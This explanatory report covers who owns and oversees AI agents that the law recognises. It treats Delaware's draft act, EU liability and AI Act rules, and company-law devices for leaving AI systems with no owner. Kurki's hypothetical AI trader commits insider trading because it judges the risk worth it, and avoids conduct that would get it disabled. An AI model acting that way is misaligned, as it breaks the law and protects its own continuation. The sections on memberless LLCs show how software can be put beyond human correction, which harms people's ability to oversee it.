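# Who should own and supervise AI systems that the law treats as persons

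## What does it mean for the law to recognise an AI system, and how far has it gone?

The law recognises an AI system when it lets the system itself, or a company that the system runs, own property, sign contracts and go to court. Legal scholars have discussed the idea since at least 1992, mostly as a thought experiment. It has become a practical matter because of AI agents, software that makes decisions and acts towards a goal without routine human direction. In April 2026 a shop called Andon Market opened in San Francisco to test how much of a retail business such software can handle. Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that an AI agent named Luna chooses the shop's stock, sets the prices and hires the staff.

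Luna is not a legal person, so the shop's debts and contracts must belong to a human or company behind it. A draft act in Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, would let an AI agent be the legally recognised manager of a new type of company. A legislature that takes this step must also decide who owns the system, who supervises it and who pays for any damage it does. The answers depend on what the law has recognised, which could be one of several things.

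### Legal persons and the bundle of powers

A legal person is anything the law lets hold rights and duties in its own name. Human beings qualify by being human, and lawyers call them natural persons. Any other legal person is a juristic person, which the law creates for practical ends. Companies are the most familiar example, but churches, states and international organisations can be juristic persons too. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, the Singapore law professor Simon Chesterman (2026) observes that all of these are groupings of human beings. He also lists a few legal persons that are not: temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the entire ecosystem of Ecuador. Given these precedents, he sees little doubt that a state could give an AI system some form of legal personality, though nothing obliges it to.

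The usual definition makes personhood sound like a switch that is either on or off. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, argues that it is closer to a bundle, whose parts a legal system can hand out separately. His objection to the usual definition is that it lets in too much. Laws against cruelty give animals rights of a sort, and slaves once had comparable protections, yet lawyers have rightly classed neither as legal persons. (He would also strike rivers and idols off the list, whatever a legislature declares, because in his view they have no value of their own and so nobody can owe them anything.)

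The parts of the bundle that matter most for an AI system are the powers to own things, make contracts and sue, and the liability to be sued and punished. Existing persons hold very different parts of the bundle. An infant has the law's full protection but cannot run a business. An adolescent may own money while a parent controls how she spends it. A company can own, borrow, contract, sue and commit crimes, but it cannot marry. Slaves in the American South before the Civil War were property and had none of these powers, but courts still punished them for crimes.

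A legislature could in principle give an AI system a single element of legal personhood, but in practice the elements depend on each other. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by independent experts convened by the European Commission, considers a driverless car that is liable for its own accidents. A car with duties and no rights is conceivable, but a victim would get nothing from it, because damages are paid out of assets. Someone would have to buy insurance for the car or give it a fund, and the experts ask who that would be. If the car is to build up its own assets, the law must also set out how it can acquire property and enter into transactions.

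The law professor Carla Reyes has outlined about the smallest set of legal powers and liabilities that could still work. She suggests that, for organisations with almost no human managers or owners, the law might let outsiders sue the organisation and let it buy insurance, but grant it nothing more. The aim would be to protect the people who deal with it.

### Direct recognition and recognition through an entity

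The law can give an AI system parts of the bundle in two ways. In direct recognition, the AI system itself is the legal person. In recognition through an entity, the legal person is a company or similar body that the AI system runs. Here, "recognised system" means an AI system in either position.

An example helps to show how much the choice matters. Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI agent to buy timber. Four separate things lie behind that plain description:

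- The model is the trained software, in essence a very large file of numbers. A developer made it and may license it to thousands of other customers.
- The running copies are the model at work. On a busy morning forty copies might be bargaining with forty sawmills, and by the evening all forty may have ended.
- The entity, if there is one, is a legal body with a name, a bank account and an entry in a state register. It might be a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American business form whose owners are called members. The furniture maker could set one up and call it Timber Buying LLC.
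- The operating firm is the furniture maker, which decides what the agent is for, sets its budget and can switch it off.

Two parties can also share the operating role. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies distinguishes a frontend operator, who decides on the use of a technology and benefits from it, from a backend operator, who keeps defining its features and provides ongoing support. Here the furniture maker is the frontend operator. The developer is a backend operator if its updates change how the agent bargains, and a single update could then alter every purchase without the furniture maker doing anything.

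If one running copy of the AI system orders 500 tonnes of oak when the furniture maker wanted 50, the legal arrangement determines who owes the sawmill. The table applies Kurki's analysis of commercial AI to this case.

| How the law treats the agent | Who owes the sawmill | Who can overrule the agent |
|---|---|---|
| As a tool | The furniture maker, for every order | The furniture maker, but only before the order goes out |
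| As a representative | The furniture maker, for orders within the agent's authority | The furniture maker, which may be able to disown an order outside that authority |
| As the manager of an LLC with an owner | The LLC, out of its own funds | A human board, if the LLC has one; the owner can also close the LLC |
| As a legal person itself | The AI system, out of its own funds | Nobody, or a supervisor whom the law appoints |

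Kurki says that investment banks' trading software is treated as a tool. It buys and sells faster than any employee could check, but it trades in the bank's name and with the bank's money, and the bank must honour every trade. The other arrangements differ from this in two ways, which he calls separateness and independency. Separateness is how far the agent's money and debts are kept apart from its owner's. Independency is how far the agent can act without someone who can approve or cancel its decisions. Either can vary without the other. For example, Timber Buying LLC could keep its funds entirely separate from the furniture maker's and still have a human board that cancels any order above a set amount, much as the adolescent owns her savings while her father has a say in what she buys.

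Recognising an AI system directly requires the law to define what the person is, a problem that using an LLC avoids. If the model is the person, one person works in thousands of firms at once, and a sawmill's claim against it might reach money it earned for a dentist. If the running copy is the person, the sawmill's debtor ceases to exist when that copy is shut down, perhaps the same day. An LLC has a fixed name and a fixed pool of assets, and it continues to exist when the operating firm replaces one model with a newer one.

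This is one reason why most of the proposals now before lawmakers use an entity. The other is that company law already supplies nearly the whole bundle, so a legislature only has to change the rule on who may manage a company, without taking a view on what an AI system is. Under Delaware's draft, the company would sign the contracts, own the property and face the lawsuits (Stan 2026, *Delaware AIC*). Even writers who see no need for AI personality tend to leave this option open. The Expert Group that considered driverless cars stressed that it was looking only at liability and took no position on company law, including whether an AI might one day sit on a board. Chesterman thinks states should not at present make AI systems legal persons, but accepts that they could create corporate structures for AI if needed, provided that any limit on liability is open and subject to the ordinary rules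 for companies.

### The state of the law in late 2026

No jurisdiction appears to have made an AI system a legal person. The closest a major legislature has come is a resolution of February 2017, in which the European Parliament (2017) asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to prepare a law on robots and liability. One paragraph lists legal solutions for the Commission to study. Most are conventional: compulsory insurance for certain kinds of robot, a compensation fund, limited liability for manufacturers and owners who pay into such a fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The last is a special legal status "in the long run", under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

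The Parliament asked for a study of the option but did not endorse it, though later accounts often make the resolution sound bolder than it was. The Parliament also said in the resolution that, at least for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. The annex sets out what the Parliament wanted in the eventual law. It recommends insurance and a fund, and its civil liability section does not mention electronic persons.

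Even in this tentative form, the suggestion met strong opposition, including an open letter to the Commission in 2018. In 2019 the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies advised against it. The group reasoned that harm from even fully autonomous technology can generally be traced to risks created by existing people or companies, and that where it cannot, new laws aimed at them would work better than a new class of person. By October 2020 the European Parliament agreed. Another of its resolutions, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), describes legal personality for AI systems as "not necessary", and the first change listed in the attached draft regulation is a clarification that AI systems have none. Instead of creating electronic persons, the draft would make frontend and backend operators each liable to the victim for the whole loss.

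Neither resolution was binding, and the Commission never proposed electronic persons. In 2022 it proposed a directive on AI liability, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 after industry resistance and because member states could not agree. Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, interprets the withdrawal as a decisive turn away from electronic personhood. That seems to overstate its significance, since the Parliament had dropped the idea more than four years earlier and the directive was about human and corporate liability. The EU does have a new law on defective products, which treats software as a product and concerns the liability of "economic operators", meaning businesses (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date brought forward by one day in the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU)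 2024/2853*. If the furniture maker's agent is defective and injures someone in Europe, the claim will be against a company that made or supplied it.

American lawmakers have gone further with legal entities. Wyoming in 2021 and Tennessee in 2022 passed laws for organisations that run on a blockchain, a digital ledger kept in sync across many computers. These organisations follow smart contracts, programs on the ledger that carry out fixed rules automatically, such as paying out money once enough participants have voted for it. According to Reyes, the Wyoming law made clear that an "algorithmically managed" business can form a limited liability company, and the Tennessee law confirmed that an organisation operated solely by smart contracts can form a legally recognised entity.

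These statutes do not make any software a person, though they sometimes come up in arguments about AI personhood. The legal person is the LLC or other entity, and the software is used to run it. The software is also very different from an AI agent. Reyes notes that most of these organisations use very passive smart contracts, which execute prewritten instructions and exercise no judgement. The statutes are relevant in a narrower but still important way, because the legislatures that passed them have accepted that a legal entity may run with very little human control over its daily business. Several states now have such laws. Quinn notes that Delaware's draft would be new in specifically allowing AI agents to be managers. As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the draft in the state's legislature.

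Older American law also covers contracts made by software, without recognising the software in any way. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute for the states, validates contracts that electronic agents conclude on someone's behalf. As Chesterman explains, the law treats the program as an extension of its user, so its mistakes bind the user just as a slip of the pen binds the writer. The furniture maker therefore needs no new law to let its agent buy timber. It would need one only to put the agent's contracts in a name other than its own or that of a company managed by humans.

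People cite two events from 2017 as counterexamples. Saudi Arabia announced "citizenship" for Sophia, Hanson Robotics' humanoid robot, and Tokyo gave "residency" to a chatbot with the persona of a seven-year-old boy. Chesterman regards both as publicity stunts and describes Sophia as essentially a chatbot with a silicone face. Baeyaert compares the EU, the United States and China and finds that all three regulate the people and institutions behind AI systems, and none treats the system as a separate legal subject. His comparison covers only those jurisdictions and dates from September 2025, so there may be an obscure exception elsewhere. Since the early 2020s, some American states have ruled out AI personhood by statute.

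### Why recognise a system at all, and what the reason implies for ownership

People who want the law to recognise AI systems give two reasons, which Chesterman calls instrumental and inherent. The instrumental reason is practical. Recognition would give an injured person someone to sue, or a sawmill a definite party to contract with. Companies are legal persons for reasons of this sort, and so were the Parliament's electronic persons, whose only function was to pay for damage. The inherent reason is that a system might have moral claims of its own. On that view, the law would owe it protection, as it does a child, whether or not anyone else found this useful. Chesterman judges that neither reason is strong enough yet.

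If the law recognises an AI system for convenience, evidence of how the system behaves is enough. Kurki argues that contracting with an AI system makes sense if a trading partner can rely on it to adjust its future conduct to what it has signed, whether or not it experiences anything. If the reason is the system's moral claims, what it experiences may be in dispute, and behaviour is a poor guide to that. Chesterman borrows the term "android fallacy" from Neil Richards and William Smart for the temptation to credit any machine that behaves socially with moral agency. A timber-buying agent could easily pass the practical test, but this would not be evidence that it has moral claims or that it lacks them.

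Different reasons for recognising an AI system as a person also lead to different rules about who may own it. If the reason is convenience, the system can be owned as a company is, and nobody thinks shareholders wrong a company by owning it. A legislature could allow one owner, many or none, choosing whichever gives victims the best chance of compensation and the system the best supervision. It could also change the rules later.

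Several writers on AI have returned to a roughly similar arrangement in Roman law. A master could grant a slave a *peculium*, a fund with which the slave traded and made contracts. The master owned whatever the slave acquired, owed the slave's creditors no more than the fund was worth, and could end the arrangement at will. Kurki thinks that an AI-run subsidiary with a single owner amounts to the same thing, and is best seen as an extension of the owner's own legal personhood. Ordinary company law instead treats a company with one owner as a separate person. The comparison still fairly describes who holds the power, since a slave could be a skilled and trusted trader and remain property.

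If the law recognises a system because of the system's own moral claims, the *peculium* looks like the problem. Kurki includes freedom from ownership by anyone else in the bundle. He imagines a society that comes to believe its household robots feel pain and passes a Robot Welfare Act against gratuitous cruelty. The robots would then have some rights, but people would still own them, much as they own dogs. In his view, the robots would probably count as legal persons only once nobody could own them and the law protected them so widely that trying to shut one down would be attempted homicide. A person could still manage such a system's affairs, as a parent does for a child, but would have to do so for the system's benefit. A right to sell the system or keep its earnings would be hard to defend.

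The reason for recognition also affects which route is suitable. Either route can serve convenience, but recognition through an entity fits badly with moral claims, because the entity holds all the rights. Kurki gives the example of a foundation for preserving an old manuscript, with an AI system as its only administrator and a rule that a newer system takes over every five years. While it is in post, the system can be said to hold claims against people who interfere with the foundation's work. At the handover, those claims pass to its successor, and the old system has none. The same would be true of Timber Buying LLC. Its contracts and bank balance would survive a change of model, and the furniture maker could delete the agent that had earned the money without breaching any duty to the company's manager.

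## How does owning a recognised system differ from owning a corporate asset?

A firm that owns an AI agent as an ordinary asset may use, sell or delete it. The firm owes the agent nothing but has to answer for what the agent does. Legal recognition can separate these rights and duties. It may move the agent's earnings and debts to another legal person while the firm keeps the power to delete the agent, or it may take that power away too. The outcome depends on which parts of ownership a statute moves and who receives them.

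### The parts of ownership

Lawyers often treat ownership as a cluster of separate rights and burdens, an approach associated with a 1961 essay by the Oxford jurist Tony Honoré. Kurki's 2017 article *Animals, Slaves, and Corporations* takes the same approach. An owner can normally use a thing, sell it, give it away and destroy it, but may lack any one of these powers and still be the owner. For example, the law can forbid the owner of a master painting to destroy it.

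Five parts of ownership matter most for an AI agent: title (the legal claim to the thing, including the power to sell it), use, profit, the power to alter or destroy, and the burden of paying for harm. Different parties can hold these parts, as with a leased lorry. The leasing company has title and gets the lorry back at the end of the lease. The haulier drives it and keeps the earnings, but may not scrap it. If the lorry hits a parked car, the haulier or its insurer normally pays. In the United States, a 2005 federal law stops states from making a rental company pay merely because it owns the vehicle, provided the company was not itself negligent.

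Ownership alone is a weak ground for liability. People usually have to pay for harm because they were careless, employed someone who was, or sold a defective product, and owners often have to pay because they have done one of these things. The burdens in Honoré's list of the features of ownership are narrower. An owner must not use the thing to harm others, and creditors can take it to satisfy the owner's debts.

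### What there is to own around an AI agent

Suppose a Delaware paint maker with a depot in Antwerp uses an AI agent to book freight. The agent compares carriers' prices, picks a carrier, fills in the shipping documents and pays. The paint maker may call it "our agent", but there is no single object for the company to own.

The core of the system is a file of numbers called the model's weights. Many developers keep the weights secret and let customers use the model over the internet. Under that arrangement, the paint maker has a service contract but no copy of the model. If it chose a model with published weights, it could keep its own copy, usually under a licence. Whether copyright protects weights is unsettled, because an automatic process sets the numbers and American copyright covers only human authorship. Developers also rely on trade secrecy and contract terms.

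The hardware and the accounts are also separate. The agent probably runs on a cloud company's servers. It pays from a bank account in a legal person's name and logs in to carriers' booking sites with passwords. The paint maker may own outright the records of past shipments and the software that connects the agent to the carriers.

If an LLC stands between the paint maker and the agent, a share in the LLC is an additional asset. It normally carries a claim to profits and some say in how the LLC is run, but it gives its holder no title to the servers, the records or the weights.

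Practical control can matter more than any of these forms of property, though it is not one itself. Whoever has the administrator's password can change the agent's instructions, redirect its payments or shut it down, whatever the contracts provide. At the paint maker, that person might be an engineer in the logistics department. If the firm defaulted on a loan, its bank might be able to seize the shipment records and the share in the LLC. It could not seize the developer's weights, and without the engineer's help it might not be able to stop that afternoon's bookings.

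In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) proposes a rule under which practical control would even determine who has title to autonomous software that nobody can trace to an owner. If the software sits on a server that only one person or firm uses, he would award it to them under the doctrine of accession, which assigns ownership by connection to something already owned. If it runs in the cloud, he would award it to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody. His reason is that the software would soon have someone to invest in it and pay tax on what it earns. The rule would also reward whoever got past the security first, so it would need a reliable way to distinguish software that has lost its owner from software that someone has just stolen.

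### What a firm already owes when the agent is an asset

Ordinarily, the agent is a tool, and its mistakes bind its owner. To adapt an example from *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, suppose a programming error makes the freight agent leave out a clause capping the charge for late collection. The contract most likely still stands, and the paint maker owes the full charge. The paint maker might recover the money from the programmer, but the carrier does not have to wait for that.

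The paint maker has no duties towards the agent in return. It can run the agent day and night, rewrite its instructions or replace it with a cheaper one. It owes duties to other people, mainly under ordinary contract and accident law, which applies to software as it does to forklifts. Two further sets of rules deal specifically with supervision.

Under Delaware law, company directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the corporation's central risks to the board's attention, and they must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. The Delaware Court of Chancery described this duty in the *Caremark* case in 1996, and the Delaware Supreme Court adopted it in 2006.

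The duty is hard to breach because shareholders who sue must show bad faith, not just carelessness. In 2019, however, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim proceed against the board of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The court did so because, on the facts alleged, the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it.

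For a paint maker, the equivalent might be the transport of flammable goods. Directors who handed this to an agent and arranged to hear nothing more about it could be in breach. However, they owe the duty to the corporation, so shareholders sue on its behalf and it receives any damages. A driver injured by the agent's mistake would receive nothing under this duty. The duty also does not require anyone to watch the agent itself. A regular report to the board on shipping accidents might be enough.

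The EU's AI Act contains more specific duties and attaches them to use instead of ownership. It calls the user a "deployer". The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* covers any natural or legal person using an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. At the Antwerp depot, the paint maker is the deployer whether it owns the agent or rents it.

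Two articles set out how people must supervise systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14, which is mostly about design, requires developers to build the system so that human overseers can understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override or reverse its output, and halt it with a "stop" button or similar control. The overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

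The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to natural persons with the competence, training and authority to do it, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used according to the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Some of these duties depend on practical control. For example, a deployer has to keep only the logs it controls, so a firm that rents its agent may have less to keep than one that runs its own copy.

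Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. A system on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Most of the standards are still missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one as published, on quality management.

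The rules on high-risk systems may never apply to the freight agent, since booking lorries is not on the Annex III list. They would probably apply if the agent also assigned jobs to individual drivers based on their past behaviour, because the list covers the management of workers. Deployers of every kind of AI system must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The European Union weakened this duty in July 2026, when it made clear that a deployer need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

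### Owning a company and owning a person

People are used to owning companies, which are legal persons, but shareholders own less than "owning a company" suggests. A share is typically a claim to dividends, a vote, and a claim to part of whatever is left once a dissolved company has paid its debts. The company itself owns its property. In a case that reached the House of Lords in 1925, a landowner named Macaura had sold the timber on his Irish estate to a company whose shares all belonged to him and his nominees. He insured the timber in his own name, and a fire later destroyed most of it. The insurers did not have to pay, because the timber was no longer his.

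The owner of a company has to act through the company. If a paint maker owns all of an LLC, it can usually replace the manager, take out profits or dissolve the LLC, but the money in the LLC's bank account belongs to the LLC. Nobody can hold an equivalent stake in a human being. A lender may have a claim on a borrower's wages, but cannot sell the borrower, vote on what he does, or dissolve him and keep his remaining assets.

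Many legal writers assume that everything must be either a person or property, and cannot be both. Kurki traces this strict division to European scholars from the sixteenth century onwards. They drew on a textbook by the Roman jurist Gaius, who had discussed slaves under both headings.

Kurki thinks the division between persons and things fails because it relies on a poor definition of a thing. If a thing is whatever is not a person, the category includes numbers and quarks, and knowing that something is a thing doesn't tell us which legal rules apply to it. He prefers to define a thing as something people can own. On that definition, an entity can be both a person and a thing, or neither. The outlaw was once neither, because the law did not protect him but did not enforce a sale of him either.

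Kurki admits that companies are a difficult example of legal persons that are also property, although they look like the best one, because arguably people own only the stock. He finds American slaves a clearer case, because they were property that the criminal law could punish. The criminal law also gave them some protection: a South Carolina statute of 1740 made anyone who wilfully murdered a slave, including his own, pay £700. Kurki also cites the law professor David Favre's proposal to treat animals as "living property". Favre's list of rights includes the right "to be properly owned", and it would let an animal own property, make contracts and claim damages for injuries while a human being still owned it.

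These examples show that a legal system can treat the same entity as both a person and property, although the history of slavery is no argument for doing so. Kurki's later book counts freedom from ownership as a part of legal personhood. That is mostly compatible with these examples if personhood is a bundle, because an entity can have many of the parts and lack that one. An AI agent could be a person in contracts and lawsuits and still be property that its owner could sell or delete.

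Owning shares in an LLC differs from owning a slave, however, and a legislature that recognised an AI system directly would have to choose between the two models. A shareholder has claims on a separate person, whereas a slave's owner had title to the person himself. An AI system has no shares unless a statute creates them. If a statute made the freight agent a person without mentioning ownership, the paint maker might argue that it still owned the software, even though the software now owned a bank account. If the paint maker then sold the software, a court would have to decide whether the buyer also got the money.

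Reasoning from companies to AI systems also requires care because the two depend on their owners differently. Kurki argues that owners help a company to be a person by contributing to what the company does as a group. An AI agent does not need its owner in this way, and can keep booking freight for months without anyone at the paint maker forming a view about it.

### One freight agent in three legal positions

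To compare the arrangements, suppose that the agent books freight for the paint maker and several neighbouring firms, and earns $400,000 a year in fees. It then books drums of paint thinner as ordinary cargo. The lorry catches fire, and the carrier and its other customers lose $2 million. In the second case below, the paint maker owns an LLC, which holds the agent, the contracts and $300,000 in the bank. In the third, nobody owns the agent, and it holds the contracts and the $300,000 in its own name. There is no insurance.

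| | Asset of the paint maker | Asset of the LLC | Legal person itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on bookings? | The agent, within the paint maker's instructions | The agent, within the LLC's rules, which the paint maker can change | The agent, subject to any supervisor whom the law appoints |
| Who gets the fees? | The paint maker | The LLC, which can pass its profits to the paint maker | The agent |
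| Who pays for the fire? | The paint maker, in full | The LLC, up to $300,000 | The agent, up to $300,000 |
| Who may delete the agent? | The paint maker | The LLC, and so in practice the paint maker | Nobody as owner; perhaps a court or regulator |
| Who owes duties to the agent? | Nobody | Nobody | Anyone who deals with it, and any guardian |

In the second and third cases, the victims are left with a loss of $1.7 million unless someone else was also at fault. The paint maker could be at fault if, for example, it had given the agent a product list that described the thinner as non-flammable. That claim would depend on the paint maker's own conduct. In the first case the victims do not need such a claim, because the agent's booking already counts as the paint maker's.

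Moving from the first case to the second may change nothing visible at the depot. The same engineer has the password and the agent books the same lorries. Delaware's existing LLC law would require the named manager to be a person, such as the paint maker, while the draft act would let the agent be the manager. In the terms of *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, the LLC's funds are only partially separate, because the LLC's creditors cannot reach the paint maker's money, but the paint maker's creditors can reach the value of the LLC if the paint maker goes bankrupt.

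The agent still holds no rights of its own when it manages the LLC. Kurki compares it to a slave whose owner makes him director of a company the owner controls, so that he runs a legal person without becoming one himself.

In the third case the agent bears its own losses, but it is not obvious that this would make it more careful. Kurki imagines an AI trader that calculates that insider trading is worth the risk. When it is caught, it pays the fines and compensation, and its designers are not liable. He thinks sanctions could still deter such a system, even one with no self-interest, because a system that pursues a goal would recognise that it cannot reach the goal if it is disabled, and would avoid conduct likely to lead to that. Courts could then order deletion as a punishment, although owners would no longer have the right to delete the system. This might suit a system that the law recognises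 for convenience, but it would be much harder to justify for one that the law recognises because of its moral claims.

The agent's independence would also be fragile. Even with its own bank account, it would run on the developer's weights and the cloud company's servers. If it fell behind on its bills, the cloud company could cut it off like any other customer. An ordinary company, by contrast, continues to exist when its landlord evicts it. A statute meant to protect the agent for its own sake would therefore have to limit what the developer and the cloud company may do with their own property.

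### The duties that recognition adds, removes and redirects

Recognition through an entity adds no duties towards the agent. The new duties are between the paint maker and the LLC, and they protect the people who deal with the LLC. For instance, the paint maker has to keep the two sets of accounts apart, and the LLC may not pay out profits that would leave it unable to meet its debts. Delaware's draft would put further duties on the company's sole owner. Direct recognition adds duties towards the agent. Customers would owe it their fees, the paint maker could no longer take that money for itself and, if the statute went far enough, somebody might have to keep the agent running. Any guardian would owe the agent loyalty.

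Recognition mainly removes the paint maker's automatic responsibility for whatever the agent does. Delaware also allows an LLC's founding agreement to reduce or eliminate the manager's fiduciary duties, leaving only the basic obligation of good faith and fair dealing that the law implies into the contract. The paint maker's own directors would still have to monitor its central risks, but they would have less reason to watch the agent, because the corporation's direct loss from a mistake like the fire would fall from $2 million to the $300,000 that the LLC holds.

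Other duties stay the same but fall on someone else. The carrier's claim is now against the LLC or the agent instead of the paint maker. Regulators may also have to direct their orders to someone else, because the law often uses ownership to identify who must act. Kurki gives the example of Finnish animal welfare officials, who can typically issue orders only to the people who own or possess the animals. A rule that a system's owner must repair it or withdraw it from use would bind nobody if the system had no owner.

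The AI Act avoids part of this difficulty by addressing deployers, but it is also hard to apply to recognised systems. If the agent came under the rules for high-risk systems and the LLC were its deployer, the LLC would have to assign oversight to natural persons. With an AI manager and no staff, it would need to hire someone or borrow the paint maker's engineer. If the agent were itself a legal person, it would arguably have to be its own deployer, since a deployer is a person who uses an AI system under its authority. Article 14 would still require that a human overseer be able to stop it. The paint maker's engineer can stop the agent because her employer owns it or has a contract to use it. If nobody owned the agent, a statute would have to give someone that authority.

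## Can an AI system be left with no owner at all?

American company law may already let a person set up an AI system in business and then leave it without an owner. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), the law professor Shawn Bayern defends a method he first described in 2014. The method uses an ordinary LLC, needs no new statute, and never makes the software itself a legal person.

A founder might want an AI system to have no owner because she does not trust people to keep to her mission. Bayern, Burri and colleagues (2017), in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, imagine a founder who wants to preserve data forever, much as the Internet Archive does with web pages and books. She would rather give the money and the task to software and make sure nobody can interfere.

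### A company whose only member leaves

Bayern's method has four steps. For the archive, they would be:

1. The founder files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the LLC adopt an operating agreement, the private contract that governs an LLC, under which the company does whatever the archive software decides.
3. She transfers the software, the computers and any intellectual property in them to the LLC.
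4. She withdraws, and the company has no members.

The second step matters most. A court only has to enforce a contract that treats the software's output as the company's decision, so it does not have to decide what the software is. The software need not be intelligent, but it would need some way to hire a lawyer, since a company that fails to answer a lawsuit can lose by default. Some scholars doubt that a contract can defer so completely to a program without being too vague to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that the founder can make hers as definite as necessary.

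He treats the third step as uncontroversial because an LLC can clearly own property. The step works if the founder owns the software. If she only rents a developer's model, the company would have no owner but would still depend on the developer, which has one.

Most of the argument is about the fourth step. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act is a model law that Florida, Wyoming and other states have followed. Under its section 701(a)(3), an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that the founder can opt out of this rule in the operating agreement. Section 105(c) lists the rules that an agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not among them. The official comment on section 701 also describes every ground for dissolution as optional except dissolution by a court or by the state. New York's statute has a grace period of 180 days unless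 the agreement sets a different one. Virginia has no default time limit.

### Would a court accept it?

Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic on this point, argues that the statutes rule out a permanently memberless company. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so in Scherer's view a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. He also thinks courts would reject the scheme as absurd, because the law exists to order human affairs.

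Bayern points out that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires" and the same statute provides for a period without members. Drafting rules for uniform laws have prohibited substantive provisions in definitions since 1953. Several states also permit "shelf" LLCs, which a lawyer can form without members and keep until a client needs one.

Bayern responds to the absurdity objection by asking how the question would reach a judge. He imagines an LLC run by a robot that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover the arrangement and sue. It is unclear what claim they would have, or who should get the house if the court undid the sale. Even if the judge found that the LLC had dissolved, it could still own property and go to court during a winding-up period, which sometimes lasts years.

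These replies establish that an LLC can exist temporarily without members, but not that it can do so indefinitely. A shelf company is meant to get its first member later, and a grace period gives people time to find a new one. An operating agreement that set the grace period at 900 years might satisfy the wording of New York's statute while defeating its apparent purpose.

The neighbours are also unusually weak plaintiffs, and the founder's heirs might have a better claim. The uniform act gives former members a share of the company's distributions unless the agreement provides otherwise, according to the notes to Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016). No court appears to have decided the point.

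### Owners in name only

The founder can avoid this dispute by keeping members who have no power. One way is to form two LLCs, A and B, with matching operating agreements. She makes each company a member of the other and then withdraws from both. Each LLC now has one member, the other LLC, and no person or company outside the pair owns either.

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) doubts that an LLC can lawfully have no members, but accepts that a pair like this probably satisfies the LLC statutes of all or nearly all states. This concession is stronger evidence than Bayern's own view because LoPucki wants to prevent such entities. Corporation statutes typically stop a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary it controls, but LLC statutes generally have no such rule.

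Bayern also describes a company with 1,000 members, all strangers paid a small fee to join. Any new decision needs the agreement of 990 of them, and 20 have taken a further fee to vote against everything. At most 980 can agree, so the software stays in control. In practice, four sympathisers would probably be enough if decisions had to be unanimous.

An LLC with one powerless member can work almost as well as an LLC with none, but only if the founder drafts the agreement carefully. Bayern calls the simplest version, in which she stays on as the sole member, "fragile". By default, she could rewrite the agreement at any time and take the company's money. The uniform act allows the agreement to prevent this by making amendments extremely difficult or subject to an outsider's consent. According to the 2016 article, LLC law also does not require members to have significant power or receive the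 profits.

A legislature that wants every AI system to have a real owner would therefore have to require a member, specify who can be one, and list the powers a member may not give up.

### English, German and Swiss law

Other countries make the method harder to use, mostly by requiring a human somewhere in the company. An English company must have at least one human director. The limited liability partnership (LLP), a cross between a company and a partnership, is more flexible. It needs two members, but both can be companies, and Bayern and colleagues see no reason in principle why those companies could not agree to treat a system's decisions as the partnership's own.

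If both members then withdrew at the same time, the LLP would not automatically end. The law makes a member personally liable for letting an LLP run for more than six months with fewer than two members, but here no member would be left to hold liable. But a creditor could ask a court to wind up the LLP, and the registrar could eventually strike it off because no member would be there to authenticate its accounts. Keeping two corporate members is safer, and these could presumably be two American LLCs that own each other.

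German lawyers have debated companies without members since 1915, when Max Hachenburg published an article on them. A GmbH, the German private limited company, can lose all its members by accident, for instance by inheriting its own shares from its only member. Hachenburg thought such a company could last indefinitely, but the prevailing view is that it can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves.

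One objection to a permanent company without members is that it has nobody to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues suggest that an AI system could make them, but this only partly answers the objection, because German law lets only human beings be directors. LoPucki is right that the sole member of a GmbH can be another company, as it is in many German corporate groups, although Bayern and colleagues state that it must be a human being. An ownerless American LLC could therefore own a GmbH, but the GmbH would need a human director.

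Swiss law rules out more of these options. A Swiss company cannot own all its own shares, directly or through a subsidiary, and only humans can sit on its board. Directors who let software make every decision might have to answer for those decisions as if they had made them themselves.

LoPucki looked at eight jurisdictions outside the United States and found that all eight require a company to have members when it is formed. Five also require human representatives, which he thinks achieves little except in Switzerland and China, because elsewhere the owner can usually dismiss a representative at will, and professional "nominee" directors do as they are told. Journalists found two people who were each listed as director of more than 4,000 companies. Even so, a nominee can refuse an instruction, give evidence or go to prison, and an ownerless American LLC may have no such person.

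### Foundations and purpose trusts

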